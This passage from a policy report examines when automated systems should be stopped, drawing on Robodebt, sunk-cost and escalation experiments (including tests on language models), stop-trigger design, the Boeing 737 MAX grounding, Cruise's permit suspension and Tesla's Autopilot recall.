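She also recommended a statutory duty on departments to help the ombudsman, which might have led to honest disclosure of the 2014 advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* makes no recommendations of its own because, it states, the government has already implemented those on the budget process and on dealings with the ombudsman.

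A 2024 law replaced the tribunal with a new Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, which advises on administrative decisions. These changes would make it harder for a department to keep losing the same argument without the public knowing.

Progress on regulating automated decisions has been slower. The government funded work on a legal framework for them, according to the Australian Labor Party's *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. In March 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

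A government department may never demand money without legal authority, and this was already true in 2015. But the rule did not specify which official had to stop the scheme or what evidence would require them to do so, and in practice it took effect only when people with false debts went to court. These gaps are a reason to add a more specific duty, although one could argue that the general rule is enough.

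## Sunk costs, political pressure and the case for fixing triggers in advance

Once the Australian government had counted Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, stopping the scheme looked like a loss. Money already spent on a system can also make stopping it look like a loss to the people in charge. Economists call such money a sunk cost if it can no longer be recovered, and the textbook advice is to ignore it.

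Suppose an agency has spent $40 million on a system that decides benefit claims. Keeping the system would cost another $10 million, bring benefits worth $20 million and cause expected harm of $25 million. Going back to manual work would cost $8 million and bring benefits worth $12 million.

| $ million | Keep the system | Return to manual work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further cost | −10 | −8 |
| Benefits | +20 | +12 |
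| Expected harm | −25 | 0 |
| Net, from now on | −15 | +4 |
| Already spent | −40 | −40 |
| Net, counting the past | −55 | −36 |

Manual work comes out $19 million ahead whether or not the agency counts the $40 million, because the same figure appears in both columns.

The $8 million for hiring and training staff and moving the files does count, because the agency has not spent it yet. If the changeover left claimants without money for several weeks, their hardship would count too. If the full cost of returning to manual work exceeded $27 million, the agency would do better to keep the system, despite the harm. Contracts can make it hard to tell which costs are sunk. A licence fee that the agency must pay next year in any case is effectively sunk, but a penalty for cancelling early is a cost of stopping.

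Ignoring past spending can also favour carrying on. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives the example of Thomas Edison's lamp factory, which was running below capacity in the 1880s. Edison raised output by 25%, which added only 2% to his costs, and sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the full cost of making a lamp. His associates thought this was a poor idea, but the extra sales made money because the factory was already there.

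### Experiments on escalation

Many people find the textbook advice hard to follow. Psychologists call it "escalation of commitment" when people put more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students played a financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Students put far more into a failing division if they had picked it themselves, perhaps because they wanted to prove their first choice right.

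Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of money already spent instead of responsibility. They told 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Forty-one students said they would spend the last 10% of the funds. Another 60 students were asked whether they would spend $1 million to start developing such a plane against the same competitor, and ten said yes. Further groups estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already "invested" put it at 41% on average, and the others at 34%.

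One explanation of the sunk-cost effect comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the hurt is proportional to the square root of the total loss. Losing $1 million from a fresh start then causes 1 unit of hurt. For someone already $9 million down, losing another million raises the hurt only from 3 units to about 3.16, so they are more willing to risk it on a rescue. Arkes and Blumer add that people hate to look wasteful, and that stopping means admitting the money was wasted.

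Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. Both groups of students faced the same further bill of $1 million, but the first would have ended up with a $10 million plane and the second with a $1 million one, which might have seemed cheap and inferior. To check this, the researchers told another group that the new plane would cost $10 million, and again only ten of 60 said yes. But that group faced a much larger bill than the students who had a plane to finish. In another question, students had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another they expected to enjoy more, and could go on only one. Just over half chose the $100 trip. But when other students had won the choice of trips in a radio contest and paid nothing, about half still chose the one worth $100, perhaps because they took the price as a sign of quality.

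In a cleaner test, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned buyers of theatre season tickets to pay full price or get a discount. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season, and the sample was only 54 people.

More recent experiments support the sunk-cost effect better than they support Staw's finding about responsibility. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people earn a lottery ticket by working for it, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% refused. About a third of that effect came from the tendency to overvalue what one owns.

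Staw's own experiment has proved harder to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Economics and Business Review*, gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than Staw had. Participants put more into the division that was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the replication left out a step in which Staw's students justified that choice in writing. This omission may matter because officials routinely justify their choices in writing. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

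Responsibility and past spending are only two of the suspected causes. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research, reviews many others. So an organisation's persistence with a bad system doesn't by itself show that sunk costs are to blame.

### Whether AI models escalate too

An agency might ask an AI model whether to keep a failing project, or let an AI agent decide, so researchers have given language models the same tests. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's scenario on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model cut the failing division's funding in both cases, and by slightly more when it had made the earlier choice itself. It then gave the division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the choice.

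The researchers then had the model play a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's tuition fees. The model now gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the researchers ran no comparison without these pressures, and an executive whose options depend on a division has a financial reason to fund it apart from any past commitment.

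Barkett and colleagues report that pairs of models conferring as equals escalated in 99% of trials, their most dramatic result. But the averages behind it are inconsistent, with shares of 0.46 and 0.99 for two groups of almost equal size and an overall average of 0.49. The finding deserves little weight until someone replicates it.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. A model might pass a textbook test because the test was in its training data, so Bose also used invented projects and varied whether the prompt named the experiment. The effect did not appear under any condition. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Malberg and colleagues that language models recommend continuing failing projects when someone mentions sunk costs.

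All of these tests used models that are now outdated. The results so far give no reason to think that language models generally share the human bias, but the role a prompt assigns may matter a good deal. An agency that wants advice on a troubled system would be unwise to tell the model that its role is to champion the system.

### From the laboratory to ministries and companies

Experimenters can hold everything else constant, so their experiments can show that past spending by itself changes some people's choices. The experiments cannot show how many ministries or companies keep harmful systems running for that reason. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, points out that most of the experiments give participants a short written description of a simple project at a single moment. The participants also learn for certain that the competing plane is better. Officials usually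 have disputed evidence, and they must also consider colleagues, careers and ministers. These pressures could make escalation worse than in the laboratory, but colleagues and auditors could also restrain it.

Even in the laboratory, results depend on the task. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect when they made actual investment decisions.

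Case studies come closer to real organisations. Barkett and colleagues list several, including the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport, which depended heavily on software. The system damaged bags and jammed in tests, and the airport opened sixteen months late, in 1995. After bringing in outside consultants, the city built a conventional system of tugs and carts as a backup, which allowed the airport to open. Having a workable fallback made it easier for the city to stop relying on the original plan.

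But researchers tend to pick cases that already look like failures. The Sydney Opera House is on the same list. It opened ten years late at about fourteen times its original budget, but few Australians now wish the government had stopped building it. Halfway through, nobody could have been sure whether it would turn out to be a success or a failure.

### When past spending is a reason

Some economists think the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs is too simple. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that in many situations it is rational to let past spending affect a decision, because the spending carries information, affects reputations, or leaves less money and time for anything else.

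High past spending on a system can be some evidence that it is worth keeping. If an agency's predecessors spent $40 million on a system, they presumably had reasons, and the present staff may not know them all. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely develop a theory in which a high sunk cost substitutes for forgotten evidence that a project was promising. In their experiment, people were more eager to finish a project after spending a lot on it if the experimenters had restricted their memory, but less eager if they could remember everything. Once the agency has measured the harm its system does, however, the amount spent can add very little information.

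Stopping a project can damage the reputation of both an organisation and its managers. Contractors may charge more or invest less if they expect an agency to abandon its projects. A manager who stops a project also reveals that he chose badly, so he may rationally keep it going to protect his career. This incentive explains why harmful systems survive, but from the public's point of view, protecting a manager's career doesn't justify the harm to other people.

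The argument from limited funds is correct and consistent with ignoring sunk costs. An agency that has spent most of its budget may be unable to afford a replacement, such as a return to manual work. It should then compare the options it can still afford, which may include switching the system off and providing nothing.

Uncertainty is another reason to hesitate, since waiting may bring better information. It often favours a pause, because destroying a system or dismissing its staff gives up the chance to resume, while leaving it running may cause irreversible harm.

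### Why a duty might replace discretion

An official with discretion must decide whether to stop an AI system when it is hardest to decide well. By then the money is spent, the minister has publicly praised the system, and next year's budget depends on it. Whoever stops the system is blamed immediately for the disruption, while the harm of continuing may fall on scattered people who do not know its cause.

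Past spending is also a respectable reason to give in public for continuing a project. In 1981 Congress was deciding whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project that had already cost $1.1 billion. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Jeremiah Denton, who called ending it "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". They concede that he and his colleagues may have had other motives, but the senators evidently expected this argument to persuade people.

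Some people deliberately use sunk costs to make a project hard to stop. Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time of any legal challenge, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and he thought nobody would then stop the industry. He was wrong about at least one plant, Shoreham on Long Island, which had cost about $6 billion when it closed in 1989 without operating commercially. A company that makes a public service dependent on its AI system before regulators have examined it would be using the same strategy, whether or not it meant to.

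A duty with a fixed trigger moves the hard decision about when to stop a system to before launch, when less money is at stake and nobody yet knows whom a shutdown would embarrass. At that point, supporters find it awkward to argue that the system should keep running with a high error rate. Later, an official who stops the system can tell the minister that the law required it. Critics can also focus on the narrower question of whether the system has met the condition for stopping.

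A fixed trigger can also help operators resist pressure to shut down safe systems. After a frightening accident, politicians may want to halt every similar system, as the US government did with deepwater drilling in 2010. If a rule states what evidence justifies a stop, the operator of a safe system can cite that rule to argue against one.

One argument against fixing triggers in advance is that people write them before they know what will happen. A threshold suitable for ordinary years may be badly wrong in an epidemic, when the service is worth much more. An experienced official might see that a cluster of errors has a harmless cause. Discretion lets officials take such facts into account, which a strict duty prevents.

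Legislators could keep some discretion by making the stop automatic but allowing a senior official to override it. The official would have to publish reasons, and the override would lapse at the next review. This reverses the usual burden, because someone would have to act to keep the system running rather than to stop it. This arrangement would still fail if ministers could easily obtain overrides.

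### Tests of limits and of new decision-makers

The laboratory evidence for such remedies is thin. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project, including setting minimum targets in advance and judging people by how they decided rather than by the result. The results were encouraging. But Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, could not reproduce the effects of accountability, despite following the original materials and procedure as closely as they could. They then tested a stronger form of accountability in a second experiment, but the replication still counts as a failure. This weakens the case for judging officials by their process, but it is less relevant to limits set in advance.

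A target that a person may ignore is weaker than a legal duty, but people break firm rules too. Pilots, for example, sometimes continue unstable approaches despite rules against doing so. A trigger is likely to work better if the system stops by default when it reaches the threshold, or if someone outside the project can demand that it stop.

Changing the decision-maker is the other obvious remedy. Staw's results suggest it should help, since people who had not made the first choice escalated less. Similarly, when Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, the share in favour of finishing it fell from 85% to 64%, still a majority. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, tested the idea directly and got mixed results.

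A newcomer may also inherit the commitment. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had spent time and money on it. Robodebt continued for about two years after a new secretary took over the department that ran it. If Baliga and Ely are right about memory, a new official with no record of why the project began is especially likely to treat its cost as evidence of its value. Whoever takes over should get the original reasons for the project, and the advice against it, in writing.

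### A simple trigger rule

A rule for stopping can compare what will happen before the next review. Stop the system if

H > B + C,

where H is the expected harm of running it until then, B is the benefit lost by stopping it for that time, and C is the cost of the stop itself, including any harm that the stop does.

Suppose a system decides 40,000 benefit claims a quarter and is reviewed quarterly. A wrong decision costs the claimant $3,000 on average. Someone reports a fault. If it is real, 10% of decisions are wrong, which costs claimants $12 million a quarter. If the report is mistaken, the errors are too few to matter. Stopping the system for the quarter would lose $3 million in benefits and cost $1 million in temporary staff.

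| Loss in $ million | The fault is real | There is no fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep running | 12 | 0 |
| Stop | 4 | 4 |

If q is the probability that the fault is real, then H is 12q, and the agency should stop when 12q > 4, that is, when q is above one third.

Suppose the agency puts q at 20%. The expected harm is $2.4 million, so it keeps the system running. If the fault turns out to be real, this is a missed stop that costs $8 million more than stopping would have. Suppose instead that the agency puts q at 50%. The expected harm is $6 million, so it stops the system. If there was no fault, this is a false stop that wasted $4 million. The agency followed the rule both times, so nobody deserves punishment for either error, provided the estimates were honest and reasonably careful.

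The rule's weak point is its estimates, which sunk costs can bias. In Arkes and Blumer's experiment, people who had invested in the plane rated its chances of success seven percentage points higher than the others did. If the people who built the benefits system estimate the chance of a fault at 30% when it is really 37%, they will keep the system running under the rule.

A trigger is therefore safer if it is something outsiders can count. If a fraction e of decisions is wrong, the quarterly harm is 40,000 × $3,000 × e, or $120 million × e, which exceeds $4 million when e is above 3.3%. Before launch, the agency could bind itself to stop if independent auditors find an error rate above 3.3% in a random sample of decisions.

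Some triggers require no such calculation. If a court or the government's senior legal adviser concludes that a system is issuing unlawful demands, the system's benefits are irrelevant, so a law could make that conclusion a trigger on its own.

### Misfires and gaming

A trigger based on an error count will sometimes go off by chance. Suppose auditors check 400 decisions and the system must stop if they find 14 or more errors. A system with a true error rate of 2.5%, which ought to keep running, has about a 13% chance of failing the audit. One with a true rate of 5% has about a 6% chance of passing. With four audits a year, the acceptable system has a 43% chance of at least one false stop. Checking 1,600 decisions would cut the acceptable system's chance of failing any one audit to about 2%, but larger audits cost more and take longer, and the harm continues while they run.

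Looking only as far as the next review can lead the agency to keep running a system it should stop. Suppose the system causes $3.5 million of harm a quarter. Stopping it for a quarter would cost $4 million, made up of $3 million in lost benefits and a one-time expense of $1 million, so the agency keeps it running and reaches the same answer at each quarterly review. Over a year the harm comes to $14 million, while stopping at the beginning would have cost $13 million. The agency can avoid this mistake by also comparing the totals over the system's expected remaining life.

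People can also game the threshold by setting it so high that the system never reaches it, or by defining errors narrowly. An agency that counts only successful appeals as errors, for example, will miss people who were wronged but gave up. If the trigger is formal legal advice, officials can leave the advice in draft, as the Department of Social Services did with Robodebt. A developer that has promised to pause at a certain level of risk has a similar incentive to judge that its model falls just short of it.

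Having an outside body do the audit helps with some of this, especially if that body draws the sample itself. A rule can also treat a missing audit as a failed one, so that an agency cannot keep a system running by declining to measure it. Audit delays can then shut down systems that work properly, so the auditors need enough staff and a deadline.

Opponents of a system can manipulate a trigger too. If a certain number of complaints forces a stop, a competitor or a campaign group can organise the complaints. Complaints are better used to force an early audit, with the stop depending on what the auditors find, though claimants with a genuine grievance then have to wait for the result.

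## The Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise's driverless cars: regulators that can stop a whole fleet

Aviation regulators already set some of their triggers for action in advance. In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated how many more crashes a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner would cause. The estimate was hundreds of times higher than the level at which the agency must act. But the FAA only had to send airlines a safety directive, which it had already done. The MAX kept flying until a second one crashed in March 2019. The FAA then grounded it for twenty months and published a list of what each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

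The grounding of the 737 MAX is the fullest example of a compulsory stop to automated control. The software at fault followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the modern sense. The closest parallel in AI is California's suspension of the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023.

### What the flight software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tend to push its nose up. Boeing wanted pilots of the older model to fly the MAX with little new training, so it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make the two handle alike. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

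The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. The sensor in use gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down, and after the pilots pulled it up, MCAS pushed it down again. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Before the first crash, most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's agreement.

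### The risk estimate between the crashes

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to tell pilots how to recover if a faulty sensor drove the nose down. Officials had removed the name of the flight-control software, MCAS, from the draft. They feared that a name missing from the pilots' manuals would confuse a crew in an emergency, according to written answers in *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Meanwhile, Boeing began redesigning the software.

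On 3 December FAA engineers finished estimating that if Boeing never fixed the 737 MAX, the fleet would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over its lifetime, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The agency's rules require at least a directive for any figure above 0.02. The crash estimate was 770 times that level, but the FAA had already met the requirement with its November directive, which left the aircraft flying. The FAA had set the threshold in advance, but exceeding it did not require grounding the fleet.

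The engineers assumed that 4,800 aircraft would eventually be in service, and that only one crew in a hundred would fail to recover when MCAS activated by mistake. The second assumption matters enormously, because the number of crashes is roughly

false activations × share of crews that fail to recover.

If one crew in 100 fails to respond correctly, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 false activations. The same activations would cause 154 crashes if one crew in ten failed.

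*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the estimate as a fatal crash every two years for thirty years. That is right for the whole fleet over its life, but airlines had only 387 of the planes by March 2019, and the FAA expected a fix by July. Spreading the estimated 15.4 crashes evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each gives one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The table applies that rate to 387 aircraft over the eight months from December to July.

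| Share of crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Expected crashes before the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15.4 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 154 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 770 | 1.4 |

On the FAA's assumption, keeping the MAX in service until July carried about a 3% chance of another crash. This was far worse than the standard for new designs, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the estimate works out to about 36 per billion hours. But regulators commonly give manufacturers time to fix faults in aircraft already in service, and someone who trusted the 1% figure could have thought the directive was enough for a few months.

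There was little reason to trust the 1% failure rate. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of telling the FAA about this test. The FAA did know of two real cases, the Lion Air crash and a flight the day before, when a different crew on the same aircraft met the same fault and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. One of the two crews had failed. Two flights cannot establish a rate, and the directive should have helped later crews, but these cases gave little support for a rate of 1%.

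Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he once chose such a number for a different fault. He asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly, got widely different answers, and settled on one in a hundred. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA says in its defence that it acted at once. Before the risk analysis was complete, it had warned pilots and decided that Boeing must change the design, and it describes the analysis as only one of its tools. Boeing told FlightGlobal (2019) that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's, but this is weak support because Boeing had an interest in the result.

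The fix was also always supposed to be ready soon. In late November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that it would take "maybe six weeks-ish". American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) gives a later target of 12 April 2019, and the House staff give July. When each delay is short, a grounding looks disproportionate each time someone considers it, even if the delays add up to a long period of risk.

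Senior officials may not have known how bad the estimate was. Engineers took it to a review board in Seattle, but Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". He acknowledged deciding that the software changes could wait, because "pilots are part of the system". The FAA refused to tell the committee who had seen the analysis.

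The FAA could have halted deliveries until the software was ready, a milder step than grounding the fleet. This would have inconvenienced airlines waiting for new aircraft without taking any out of service. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes, including the Ethiopian one that crashed in March. The airline received it in mid-November, more than two weeks after the Lion Air crash.

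### The order in which regulators grounded it

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Its regulator pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after take-off. The European Union's aviation safety agency followed on 12 March, after Australia, Singapore and several other countries. On 11 March, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data on which to act, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). On the evening of 12 March, its acting head, Dan Elwell, still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, and the United States followed later that day.

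The FAA was waiting for evidence that the crashes had the same cause. It had received flight data on 11 March, but the data weren't detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air flight, according to an inspector general's review quoted by AVweb. Early information about how the crew had configured the Ethiopian aircraft also suggested that MCAS might not have been involved, since it works only when the wing flaps are retracted. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing told Bahrami that investigators had found a flap mechanism in the retracted position, and showed him that the two flight paths matched. He went to Elwell's office and said that they had to ground the fleet.

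The other regulators acted only on the resemblance between the crashes, and they had the better argument. By the FAA's estimate, the chance of a second MCAS crash between late October and early March was only about 1%. When two new aircraft of the same type crashed in similar ways within that time, officials had good reason to doubt the estimate, even before they had proof of the cause. If the resemblance had been a coincidence, airlines would have had to cancel flights for some days or weeks. The FAA carried out another risk analysis on 12 March and told FlightGlobal that it supported the grounding.

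The Department of Transportation's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had broadly followed its procedures, but had not updated its guidance in over a decade and had little data on how pilots react to emergencies. HSToday lists seven recommendations. One is to document how the agency decides whether to ground a fleet, but none would set a level of risk at which it must ground one.

The FAA has acted faster since. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, one of the MAX models, in flight. Nobody died. The next day, the agency grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. That decision was easier because the failed part was obvious and airlines could inspect the other aircraft within weeks.

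### How the MAX returned to service

The return took place in five steps:

1. **Halt.** The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) barred US airlines from flying the two MAX models and barred everyone else from flying them in US territory.
2. **Investigation.** With Boeing, airlines, foreign regulators and independent panels, the agency identified seven safety issues that had played a part in the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).
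3. **Fix.** Boeing rewrote the flight-control software and changed other parts of the aircraft.
4. **Validation.** The FAA and foreign regulators tested the changes and the new pilot training.
5. **Return order.** On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted the prohibition and replaced it with a directive listing the work each aircraft needed.

The new software compares the two sensors and switches the automatic function off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also accounts for the pilot's corrections, limits how far the system can push the nose down, and cross-checks the flight computers' commands. During simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots found another problem with how quickly a crew could recover from a computer fault, and Boeing redesigned the system to use both flight computers at once. The FAA would have missed this problem if it had let the MAX return with the original fix.

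For the original design, the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. About 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. This time the FAA itself decided whether the changes met its rules. A panel of experts with no past involvement in the MAX also reviewed the software, and one member, Matthew Kiefer, told the House hearing that nobody had pressed them for a particular conclusion or held them to a timetable. However, the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. Those tests bore on the same assumption that had made the 2018 estimate so unreliable.

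Before carrying passengers, an existing US aircraft needed:

- the new flight-control software;
- new display software to warn pilots when the two sensors disagree;
- revised emergency procedures in its flight manual;
- rerouted wiring to the stabiliser;
- a test of both sensors;
- a flight without passengers to confirm that everything worked.

Pilots also had to complete new training, including time in a simulator, and airlines had to do maintenance on aircraft that had stood idle for over a year. Each newly built aircraft needed its own certificate from the FAA. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) leaves open the possibility of barring foreign-registered aircraft from US airspace if their home regulator does not require the same changes or equally safe alternatives.

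The stabiliser wiring had not caused either crash. Engineers found the problem while the fleet was grounded, and fixing it became another condition for the return to service. A long stop gives investigators time to find such faults, but the conditions for restarting can also grow well beyond the reason for stopping. Other regulators then made their own decisions. Europe allowed flights again in January 2021. China published its conditions that December, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on a MAX until January 2023.

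### Who answered for the crashes

Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. In 2022 the company paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million to settle the securities regulator's charges that they had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. Neither of them admitted or denied the charges. Boeing also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight.

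The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and improved its compliance. After the panel blew out in January 2024, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department made a new deal that required no guilty plea but committed Boeing to about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request, although he doubted that the deal would hold Boeing to account.

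Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the 737's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Prosecutors charged nobody at the FAA. Bahrami retired in 2021.

The criminal charges all concerned misleading the FAA before the first crash, much as the corruption findings over Robodebt concerned misleading officials. Nobody was charged for leaving the aircraft in service between the crashes, when both Boeing and the FAA knew what MCAS could do. Such a charge would have been hard to prove, since the FAA had formally accepted the interim measures.

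### The Cruise collision and what regulators knew

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

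By the next morning, senior staff at Cruise knew about the dragging. In video calls with regulators that day, they played footage from the car but did not mention what happened after it first stopped. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that connection problems might have kept some officials from seeing the rest, and that staff had wrongly let the video "speak for itself". They did not find that the staff had intended to deceive. But connection problems cannot explain why Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

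The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October, after another agency had told it about the dragging. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four rules. Two allow the department to act if it finds the vehicles unsafe for the public or the testing an unreasonable risk. A third covers a company that has "misrepresented any information related to safety". The fourth imposes a duty to stop testing, because it says the department "shall immediately suspend" a testing permit if immediate suspension is required for public safety. But the department judges when that is, so the duty adds little to its power to suspend.

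Misrepresentation is a useful trigger for suspension, because a regulator that depends on a company's reports cannot judge the risk once it has reason to doubt them. It also gives the company a reason to disclose bad news. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) lists Cruise's failure to disclose the full details as one of two reasons for the suspension, along with safety. Had Cruise been open about the dragging, the DMV might have let it keep some cars on the road while it corrected the software. The DMV had taken a milder step that August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed.

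The suspension had no end date. Cruise could challenge it within five days, according to the Times of San Diego, and could keep testing with a safety driver. The DMV gave the company the steps for getting its permits back but did not include them in its announcement. The FAA, by contrast, published its proposed conditions for the MAX and took public comments on them. Publishing the conditions lets outsiders judge whether a regulator is asking too much or too little.

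### The company's pause and the end of the business

California's order did not apply in Arizona, Texas or Florida, where Cruise also operated. Two days after the order, the company voluntarily paused driverless service everywhere, and in November it stopped its supervised cars as well. It recalled 950 cars to correct how the software behaved after a collision. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

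The penalties were small compared with the more than $10 billion GM had by then spent on Cruise. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and the company paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, imposed a further $112,500 penalty.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. In 2024 it returned to a few cities with people at the wheel, but it never resumed driverless rides for the public. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension was therefore not the only cause, but Cruise lost a year to it while its rival Waymo expanded.

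It is hard to say whether the stop was proportionate. The human driver caused the original collision, and Cruise corrected the dragging fault within weeks, but the DMV could not know what else the company had left out. Suspending two permits was a reasonable response to that doubt, and the department left Cruise a supervised way to resume driverless operations.

### Recalls that leave the cars on the road

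The federal regulator, NHTSA, relies mostly on recalls instead. Carmakers do not need its approval before they sell a vehicle, but it can require a recall if it finds a defect. It began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and examined 956 crashes. It concluded that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention.

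Tesla disagreed but agreed to a recall in December 2023. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and the remedy was the over-the-air update described earlier, which added warnings and stricter checks on drivers. Autosteer remained available throughout. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation, this time into whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had continued to crash and drivers could reverse part of the change.

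Disabling Autosteer until Tesla had proved the fix would have been closer to what the FAA did with the MAX. It would also have taken away a feature that careful drivers had paid for, when the evidence about its overall effect on safety was disputed. But under the recall, Tesla did not have to show that the update was adequate before people used Autosteer again, so it was left to NHTSA to start gathering evidence of crashes all over again.

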